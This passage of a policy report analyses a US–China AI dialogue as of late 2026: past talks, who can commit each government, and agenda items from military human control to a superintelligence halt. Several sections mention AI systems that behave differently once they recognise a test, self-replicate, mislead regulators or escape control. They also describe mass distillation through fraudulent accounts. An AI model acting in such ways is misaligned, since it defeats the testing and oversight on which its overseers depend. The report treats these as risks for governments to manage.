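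- **Payment for attendance.** If the rival demands chips or tariff cuts merely to attend, the government should postpone the next session until it drops the demand.
- **Missed deadlines.** If the two sides miss two agreed deadlines in a row without a good explanation, officials should stop meeting and ask their leaders whether they still want a result.
- **Delay at home.** If a ministry has put off security or safety work to protect the mood of the talks, it should resume the work at once and accept that the rival may walk out.

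None of these is a reason to close the incident channel, which matters most when the two governments trust each other least.

Each suspension should have a review date, so that a pause does not become permanent through neglect. The government should tell its rival the conditions privately, but there is a case for not publishing them. If they were published, opponents in either country would know exactly which leak, accusation or missed meeting would end the talks.

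## Finding out what each government wants and who can commit it

The United States and China have sent delegations to discuss AI once, and the meeting achieved almost nothing. An official planning further sessions needs to know why, and who on the other side could keep a promise about superintelligence.

### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation to Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra handled technology on President Biden's National Security Council and later joined Anthropic, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Commerce Department officials went with them. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration,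 which regulates Chinese chatbots.

The Americans wanted to compare approaches to the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about China's misuse of the technology. They had told reporters in advance that American technology controls were not negotiable. The Chinese delegation protested against those controls and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. Yang could report no gain to Beijing beyond having delivered the protest.

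Neither government has fully explained why there was no second round. When Sullivan visited Beijing that August, the two sides still planned one. In November Biden's party lost the presidential election, which left Chinese officials little reason to open a new subject with a departing administration. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. In April 2025 the new administration had still not indicated whether it would continue the talks, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories.

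Camp and Bachman call the results of the talks modest and consider the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the most significant. The Geneva meeting probably did little to produce the statement, because according to Sullivan's timeline, work on it began before the delegations met.

The talks failed for three reasons, even though Yang had the relevant ministries beside him. As a department head managing relations with Washington, he could deliver a protest but could not change China's AI policy. The Americans had ruled out the subject China cared about most and offered nothing in its place. Finally, Chhabra's job ended with the administration he served. The 2026 dialogue has more senior leaders, but it could still fail for the last two reasons.

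### Four kinds of evidence about Beijing

American officials can study what Chinese leaders say and plan, what China's AI safety body does, what Chinese scientists warn about, and how Chinese companies behave.

Xi's speeches matter because officials take their language from them. In Shanghai in July 2026 he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. The paper also quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

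After such speeches, a Chinese negotiator can discuss loss of control without political risk. But Xi and Ding did not offer to give anything up, and MIRI selected the encouraging statements. Xi also told Trump at the Shenzhen summit that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports this in one sentence, after trade, drugs, migration and fraud.

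Official plans are better evidence of priorities, because ministries have to meet the targets in them. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it has no comparable figure for safety.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. It is the body that foreigners most easily mistake for a negotiating partner. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its launch to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but those are government offices that test models. Its leaders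 credibly claim government support, although its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

Some of CnAISDA's members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. CnAISDA can therefore introduce an American engineer to the right Chinese engineer, but nothing in its known mandate lets it commit Chinese companies to anything. Singer and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, so an official should ask whether the mandate has grown since then.

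The scientists are the most outspoken. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and a leading figure in CnAISDA, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. He said in April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

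Their warnings are probably sincere, since Zeng had already signed a call to pause large AI experiments, and the pause would have applied to his own country's companies. Like American scientists' warnings, they are weak evidence of government policy. But Chinese academics often carry ideas to the leadership, and Singer and colleagues think the group may have influenced one of Xi's speeches.

Many of these voices also come from Tsinghua University. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, Yao works there, and CISS runs its talks with Brookings there. An American visitor who hears the same worry from three people at Tsinghua should give it less weight than if it came from the industry ministry, a provincial government and a developer.

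Companies' conduct is the best guide to what a limit would have to restrain. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, but he was also courting investors. Moonshot's behaviour is more informative because the company accepted a loss of performance for safety. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot still released the model's weights openly, so it cannot recall the model if someone finds a way to misuse it.

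### Whether Beijing seeks superintelligence

Experts who read the same Chinese plans disagree about what Beijing is trying to build. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, argues in CISS's June 2026 collection that the US bets on ever more capable models, while China puts applications first. He says China spreads computing power, data and AI tools through the economy and treats general intelligence as something that may grow out of them. He also points out that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

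*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, takes the opposite view. Johnson traces the pursuit of general AI to a 2017 national plan that listed theories of "general" AI among its research targets. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city adopted measures to explore "new paths" towards it. Shanghai followed in 2025. Johnson thinks China's government pursues research breakthroughs and wide use together because applications bring in money and political support while the research continues.

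Johnson's local evidence is good, since a city that funds an institute for general AI evidently wants general AI. His reading of the national texts is weaker. He says a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions", but concedes that Xi did not use the term, and much of the 2025 plan he cites concerns factories, shops and public services. The texts are also hard to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which includes ordinary chatbots.

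Lu's argument has a gap too. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, used the term when it called for attention both to developing general AI and to preventing its risks. Lu could reply that one sentence from a meeting is not a strategy, but it is hard to argue that the leadership has no interest in the subject.

Neither of them shows that the Chinese government has decided to build superintelligence. Only Wu names it as a goal, and he speaks for a company. If Lu is right, China could accept a limit on superintelligence without giving up much, because factories and hospitals can use much weaker systems, but if Johnson is right, Beijing would see the same limit as a demand to give up a national project. An official can look for evidence that would help distinguish these possibilities, such as a state decision to concentrate scarce chips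 in one very large training run. Heavy spending on data centres would not help, because both strategies need them.

### What China wants, and why it is suspicious

Chinese officials have asked for much the same things since Geneva. They want fewer chip controls, which Washington should not relax merely to get a meeting. They also want the US to treat China as an equal. Xi describes the relationship as one between two major countries based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and a dialogue led by a vice-premier and an American cabinet secretary already gives him some of that.

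They also want a say in the rules. In July 2026 Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said that countries should be free to choose AI products without taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). In September the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue with Washington and in the same briefing called for a central UN role, as Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports. Beijing can pursue talks with Washington, a central UN role and the world AI organisation it has proposed all at once. But an agreement that looked like two powers setting rules for everyone would undercut its standing with developing countries. Sun Chenghao of CISS is careful to say that cooperation is not meant to create a "G2".

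Chinese officials may believe AI is dangerous and still suspect a trap when Americans propose measures to reduce risk. They look for the advantage to the US, and they can often find one. If both countries agreed to train no model larger than today's largest, the US would keep its lead in chips and unreleased models, while China would have promised not to catch up. Openness can also favour the stronger side, because the weaker side may reveal how far behind it is.

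The suspicion also comes from the history of nuclear diplomacy. China has proposed that nuclear states promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, and the US has refused. The US prefers notifications, hotlines and exchanges about doctrine, which China has often suspended or declined. Each country tends to propose the measure that would constrain it least. In the CISS collection, Sun recommends first deepening the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, rather than rushing into detailed military talks, and Qi Haotian raises no-first-use again.

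An American delegation could reduce the suspicion by asking China to make the first proposal on risk, in writing. This would not settle the dispute over chips, which is real, but Washington would learn whether Beijing objects to the substance of American proposals or to their source.

### What Washington wants, and who speaks for it

Bessent leads for the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to Anadolu Agency, he also suggested protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China faces these dangers too, so the aims are well chosen.

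Trump's own remarks have varied more. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership. Early in November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he said that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he was objecting to global rules that could constrain the technology.

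These positions can be reconciled. Trump seems willing to accept precautions that barely slow the US, and to reject rules made or enforced by others. A warning line is a precaution he could accept, and a shared testing method might be too. He would probably reject a limit on superintelligence unless someone persuaded him that China would be bound just as tightly, or that the system would be uncontrollable and therefore useless to whoever built it first.

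The Treasury leads because the dialogue grew out of the trade talks. The president listens to Bessent, who already knows He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads for China. But the Treasury does not test AI models. The expertise to do that is mainly in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that succeeded the American AI Safety Institute, and in the national laboratories.

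The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a third body, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name refers to AI in general. The September summit texts predate the Force, so they do not settle how it should work with the Treasury. Clayton could tell negotiators much about Chinese projects. But if he also became the main contact for technical exchanges, Chinese engineers would assume that anything they shared went straight to American intelligence agencies.

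Responsibilities on the Chinese side are unsettled too. In September China's commerce ministry named He and Bessent as the two leads and said it would keep in touch with Washington about follow-up work within the trade mechanism, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a National Business Daily report. Four days later the foreign ministry's spokesman spoke for an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. If trade officials and diplomats each think they are in charge of the AI talks, an American message could reach one ministry but not the other.

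### The quarrel over copied models

American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can acquire some of the strong model's abilities this way at much lower cost, without ever obtaining its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chinese officials have rejected such accusations as baseless.

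Anthropic is an interested party, but it is also the company best placed to see who uses its systems. Its figures would show extensive copying, but not how much of the Chinese models' ability came from that copying. Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use on their own models. Using it on another company's model violates the terms of service but isn't always clearly illegal. US officials tend to describe it as theft, while a Chinese company can present it as learning from answers it paid for.

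In talks, American officials who believe that Chinese companies are copying models will hesitate to share testing methods, because these might reveal how the safeguards work. An American company that slowed down for safety would also gain less time if rivals could copy its best model within weeks. A Chinese promise to stop copying would therefore be valuable to Washington.

Beijing could make such a promise without conceding past guilt, as it did on commercial hacking in 2015. Companies can also partly check compliance themselves by watching for suspicious accounts. But a dispute about commercial copying could take up every session of a dialogue on safety, so the two governments would do better to handle it in the trade talks. They still have reason to use the safety dialogue to discuss any copied model that has lost the original's protections against helping someone make a weapon.

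### What an American promise is worth

No federal law requires AI developers to keep a promise the president makes to China. This matters most for superintelligence, because private companies would build it.

| American promise | Can the president deliver it alone? | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials will answer a warning line | Yes | A later president's order |
| Humans will control nuclear weapons | Yes | A later president's order |
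| China will get easier access to chips | Largely, under present law | A new law from Congress |
| Companies will report large training runs | Perhaps, with emergency powers | A court or a later president |
| Companies will not build superintelligence | Probably not without a new law | A court, or a company that refuses |

The US has already tried what the fourth promise would require. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order fifteen months later. If Biden had promised China that the US would always collect those reports, Trump could still have legally revoked the order and broken the promise.

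A president cannot easily fill the gap by signing an international agreement. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that President George W. Bush could not order Texas to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, because Congress had not made the treaty obligation part of domestic law. The case concerned a murder trial, but a president would face the same difficulty in telling a company to stop training because of an understanding with Xi. A treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present. An ordinary law needs a majority in both houses, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

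Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, the power closest to what a superintelligence agreement would need. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin only in mid-2028, the year Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence.

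California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told a Chinese state-media commentator that Washington might move slowly and that his state could go first, Wallstreetcn reports. California can regulate the companies based there, but the Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. Only the federal government could therefore make a promise to Beijing, though state law could help carry it out.

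China's government can command its AI companies more easily than the American government can. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, and the Communist Party can order a developer to stop without waiting for a vote. But outsiders would find it much harder to learn whether the party had given such an order or quietly reversed it. In the United States, journalists, courts, employees and legislators make a broken promise difficult to hide.

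The further away superintelligence is, the more it matters whether a commitment would outlast the president who made it. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If superintelligence is likely to arrive in 2028, a personal commitment from him would cover most of the dangerous period, provided he kept it and companies complied. If it is ten years away, China would be relying on at least two more presidential terms, and an agreement without a law behind it would be worth much less. Officials who are most worried about short timelines therefore have the most reason to accept a promise without a law behind it now.

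### Rules at home: first or in parallel

Some Americans want the US to pass domestic rules before negotiating. American delegates could then tell China exactly what American companies must do, and Beijing could not dismiss the offer as empty talk. The history of climate diplomacy supports this approach. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the US without binding developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, so other governments had spent years negotiating with American officials who could not commit their country.

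The Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, went better. The US banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before governments signed the protocol. The Senate approved it unanimously in 1988, and in 1990 Congress passed a detailed law to carry it out. The US had an easier task than it would with AI, because manufacturers were developing substitutes and no country expected refrigerants to give it global dominance.

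Waiting for a complete law before opening talks can cause a deadlock when countries are racing each other. Opponents of regulation in Washington argue that it would let China win, and Trump accepts guardrails only if they would not. Chinese opponents can say the same about the United States. If each government waits for the other to regulate, neither will. Talks can break the deadlock by showing legislators what the other side would accept, and negotiators can cite a bill that is moving through Congress.

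Congress could authorise a limit on training that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has adopted an equivalent one, and lapses if China abandons it. American companies would not have to slow down alone, and Beijing would know that the president had the power to carry out a deal. The weak point is the certification, since a president under pressure might grant it on poor evidence or refuse it despite good evidence.

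Some domestic rules don't need to depend on what other countries do. A government cannot report on its companies' most dangerous research unless the companies report to it, so a federal reporting law would help the US whether or not talks succeed. Gilad Abiri, in a November 2026 Caixin article on the next step for the dialogue, proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The countries could compare their requirements and improve them without signing anything. The case for waiting is much stronger when a delegation wants to promise a binding limit that its government has no power to enforce.

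### Matching counterparts

A useful counterpart needs political authority, technical knowledge and access to the companies. Few officials in either country have all three, so each government will probably need a small team. The table lists plausible candidates.

| What the team needs | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Political authority | Bessent, with direct access to Trump | He Lifeng, a vice-premier and Politburo member |
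| Technical knowledge | CAISI and the national laboratories | The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Access to companies | The Commerce Department, through voluntary testing agreements | The industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration |

Camp and Bachman recommend bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks and giving American national laboratories a central role. They work at one of these laboratories, but their advice is sound, because engineers can find out in an afternoon whether two governments mean the same thing by "loss of control", while diplomats may take months to notice a difference. An official could assemble the team in five steps.

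1. **Start from the promise.** Write down what the other government would have to do, in one sentence. A promise to answer warnings needs a duty office, while a promise to stop a training run needs someone who can give a company an order.
2. **Trace who could carry it out.** Ask which office would issue the instruction, who could overrule it and which company would receive it. Job titles are a poor guide. A Chinese ministry and an American department with similar names may have very different powers over developers.
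3. **Name one person for each need.** The political lead should not also serve as the technical lead merely to keep the delegation small. CnAISDA can suggest Chinese experts, but a ministry should confirm that it will act on what they agree.
4. **Test their access.** Each side could ask the other to supply, within a week, the names of emergency contacts at its five largest developers. The request reveals no technical secrets. A team that cannot meet it will not be able to stop a runaway system.
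5. **Choose successors.** Each lead should have a career official as deputy, with copies of every document and a direct contact on the other side, so that an election or a dismissal does not end the talks as it may have ended Geneva's.

The incident channel gives both governments an early chance to try this. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He could each name an office before their presidents meet in Miami, without needing a new law.

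## Choosing the agenda

The September texts let the US–China AI dialogue cover any "risks and benefits" of AI, so Bessent and He have to choose its subjects. Officials and researchers have proposed six main ones. From roughly the easiest to agree on to the hardest, they are human control of major military decisions, methods for testing models, keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups, securing models against theft, red lines on self-replication and self-improvement, and limiting or halting the development of superintelligence.

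### Human control of major military decisions

This is the one subject on which American and Chinese presidents have already agreed on wording. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Sullivan. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. The sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, and it came without definitions, inspections or a body to follow it up.

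It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems. An army could still let AI read radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US had made a broader promise to keep people involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions.

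CNN reported in September 2026, in a story CCTV News retold, that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence report wrongly described it as carrying nuclear material. Just before they would have boarded, an officer looked again and found that an analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. People were in charge throughout but nearly acted on the chatbot's mistake. The two governments could therefore add a rule that nobody may order the use of nuclear weapons because of an AI-generated warning until people have confirmed the warning from a separate source.

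In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi may have extended the principle to other military decisions. The evidence is mostly an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day, as AsiaOne reports. Xinhua's official account of the meeting is quite different.

| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Military decisions | AI in general |
| Main point | Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | The two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
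| Status | Trump and Xi agreed on it | Xi called for it |
| Trump's part | He made the agreement with Xi | He wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" |

Bessent uses "SI" to mean AI of any kind. Xinhua uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" when it reports Trump's remarks and the ordinary term for AI when it reports Xi's.

Xi had already used the same phrase in Shanghai on 17 July, as CCTV reported at the time, and he made a similar appeal at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Perhaps Xi agreed to something specific about military decisions and Chinese officials chose not to publish it. Or Bessent may have taken a standard Chinese phrase as consent to a narrower American one. Xinhua did not deny an agreement, but Beijing could easily disown one that its own account leaves out.

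Bessent also changed his wording during the interview, from "any" military decisions to saying that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because sailors cannot react fast enough. Only the first wording would forbid this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

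The obvious next step is to write the understanding down and define "major". The definition could reasonably start with attacks on the other country's territory, forces or satellites. This would lower the risk that a software error starts a war, without requiring either side to give up a weapon. China has a further reason to want a written text, because the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy this year to make American forces "AI-first".

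Neither side could check such a promise, but a written rule would at least give each government something specific to complain about. More seriously, the subject has little to do with superintelligence, since a system that had escaped its makers' control would not wait for an officer's approval. The two governments should therefore finish this item quickly. Russia, which once opposed similar language, could take it up elsewhere. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

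### Methods for testing models before release

Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing practices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, suggested topics for such an exchange at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He proposed that engineers compare ways of measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and ways of testing systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He also wanted them to discuss how to build sandboxes, or sealed test environments, that would actually contain such systems.

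Both countries would gain, because a model that behaves well only during tests could deceive its own developer. Abiri also sees pre-release requirements as the natural next subject after incident reporting, which helps only after something has gone wrong.

The main worry is that knowledge about safety can help a rival build stronger AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's ratings of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical safety research, considering for each whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or let a malicious partner do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

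| Area | Example | Main danger of cooperating | How hard to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Proving how much compute a training run used | A partner builds in a hidden way to cheat, or learns how a data centre is protected | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or research software | A partner uses them to build stronger models | Harder |
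| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon | The tests expose sensitive security information | Harder |

The ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' own judgements, and nobody has measured how much information such projects leak. The researchers also did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so cooperation on a subject could be safe and still achieve very little.

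The study places testing in a harder area, which creates a difficulty for Bessent's plan. But much of what he and Sheehan want could take the form of a protocol, a written procedure that specifies which dangers a developer must test for, at what stage, and which results should stop a release. Each country can then write its own questions and keep the answers to itself. This matters a great deal for biological weapons, because a list of good test questions also shows a weapon maker what they need to know.

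Sharing this kind of knowledge has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the US shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

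### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups

Sullivan warns that terrorists could use AI to paralyse power grids and other infrastructure, create new biological weapons that evade detection, or launch lethal drones with almost no warning. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have these tools, so both would gain from an agreement. Each government would make its developers test frontier models for such abilities and block or remove any they find before release. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* recommends a subgroup of the official dialogue for this purpose.

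*Promising Topics* also contains the most systematic comparison of what the two countries have written about AI. The researchers collected 44 official and corporate documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and sorted 430 passages from them by subject. They rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

| Overlap | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Strong | Reliability, telling users how a system works, consulting outside groups, using AI to improve safety |
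| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, model testing, cybersecurity (including theft of models), registration of models |
| Weak | Privacy, disclosure of information, liability, controls on data and compute |

The overlap is strong mainly on consumer protection issues and weak on compute controls, which a limit on superintelligence would probably need.

The two sides can mean different things even when they use the same words. A Chinese government think tank tests models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but it treats this knowledge as a form of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials under Biden were more concerned with whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than an internet search would. A model that refuses to print a recipe could pass a Chinese-style test but still fail the American one if it helps a chemist fix a failed experiment. A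 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later version omitted the reference.

The sample is also dated. Executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from the Biden order on AI that Trump revoked. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. Shared wording can help a delegation choose an opening topic, but it shows very little about what either government would give up.

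The hardest obstacle is that Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Anyone who downloads a model can try to strip out its safeguards. If Washington demanded an end to open releases, Beijing would see this as an attack on a successful business strategy. A narrower rule would apply only to models that reach an agreed level of danger in tests, and would let developers publish the weights after removing the dangerous knowledge. Moonshot tried removing such knowledge from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of its hacking skill, so this method may not be enough.

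### Securing models against theft

Thieves who stole the weights of a frontier model could run it without its owner's monitoring and train away its safeguards. The two governments could agree on minimum standards for protecting weights and on ways for outsiders to confirm that companies meet them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on cryptography designed for very large models and on checks that would reveal neither the weights nor a company's particular defences. Countries have long worked together on public standards for encryption while keeping their own systems secret.

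Companies in both China and the United States worry about theft. *Promising Topics* cites a 2021 report in which Chinese AI companies raised the possibility of stolen models, and a later Tencent report that proposed measures to prevent leaks from inside a company. Better security would protect Chinese developers' investments as much as American developers'.

But each government probably regards the other as the most capable thief of model weights. An American official who helps a Chinese company improve its security may be closing a route that American intelligence agencies use, and Chinese officials face the same conflict. The two sides could avoid part of the problem by designing the standard to stop criminals. RAND defines five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each level should stop. The third is meant to withstand organised cybercriminals and insiders, while the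 fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Washington and Beijing could reasonably agree on the third level and each work on the fifth alone.

This would not reassure Americans who fear that China will reach superintelligence through theft. American companies can address that fear by improving their own defences, without waiting for Beijing.

### Red lines on self-replication and self-improvement

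Scientists have gone further than governments here. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings that bring together Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, proposed five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
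- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

The list is a useful draft that respected people in both countries have accepted, though it binds neither government. In the 2024 documents, *Promising Topics* found some Chinese concern about self-replication and systems that evade human control, but much more American concern.

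Self-copying is the easier half of the first red line. No company has a commercial reason to want a model that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission, so developers would give up little by promising to prevent this. Engineers can also test whether a model is able to copy itself by giving it the opportunity in a sealed environment.

Self-improvement is a much harder topic, because companies in both countries expect to profit from it. Neither Zhipu's planned "fully self-training" model nor Anthropic's use of AI in its research necessarily violates the scientists' wording, which allows a system to improve itself with human approval and help. A manager could approve a month of automated research in one email, and the company could say it had respected the red line even though nobody understood the changes.

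Negotiators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. They might require engineers to review each important change before using it in a frontier model, or to stop an automated research project if they can no longer explain its results. Companies will object, correctly, that this would slow their most productive work. But both governments have an interest in keeping these systems understandable and correctable by people. If the governments cannot agree on a rule for self-improvement, that should not delay the promise on self-copying.

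### Limits or a halt on building superintelligence

A limit might cap the size of a training run, while a halt would stop anyone from building superintelligence until certain conditions were met. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both signed. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that develops the same idea in more detail.

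If superintelligence would escape its makers' control, both countries would be much better off not building it. Hinton told CCTV News that the US and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country now wants AI to take over. The comparison holds only if leaders believe the danger is real. Everyone could see what a nuclear weapon did, but some officials still expect superintelligence to be a powerful tool that people can control.

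There is a case for raising the subject soon even if no early agreement is likely. The other five items would make accidents less likely or less damaging, but they would allow developers to keep going. If alignment research needs many years, as Lifland believes, these measures may not be enough. Raising the subject would also help show whether Beijing wants superintelligence at all, which is unclear from Chinese strategy documents. An American delegation might not get an honest answer if it asked directly, but even an evasive answer would reveal something.

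Many people with negotiating experience would advise against an agenda based on arms control. When James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, was asked at a Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he said, "The short answer is no." He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data such negotiations need, and he preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

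Trump's opposition to global rules on AI is another obstacle, because an American official who proposed a halt would be contradicting the president. If the Chinese delegation proposed one, Americans might suspect a trick to stop the United States while China caught up.

A halt could favour either side. Chinese officials may suspect that it would preserve the American lead, but China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that top Chinese models were only about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. With such a small gap, China would lose little from a halt, and the US would give up the chance to pull ahead. The estimate probably understates the gap, because scores bunch together when models approach the top of a test and the comparison leaves out unreleased American models. This uncertainty could help negotiators, because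 a deal is easier to reach when neither side is sure that it would lose out.

Amodei's fear that a pause would let an authoritarian state get ahead is a strong argument against stopping alone. It is weaker against a mutual halt, provided each side could check on the other. A halt would also delay any medical and scientific benefits that only superintelligence could bring. The delay would harm people who die in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence could have cured, and supporters of a halt should acknowledge this.

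Lewis and Trump give good reasons not to open with a draft treaty, but a delegation could still open by asking, "What evidence would convince your government that nobody should go further, and what would it do then?" Asking this would not commit anyone to a halt, and the two countries would not be making rules for the world. Lewis's point about missing data is also a reason to ask early, since the answers would show which data each government needs.

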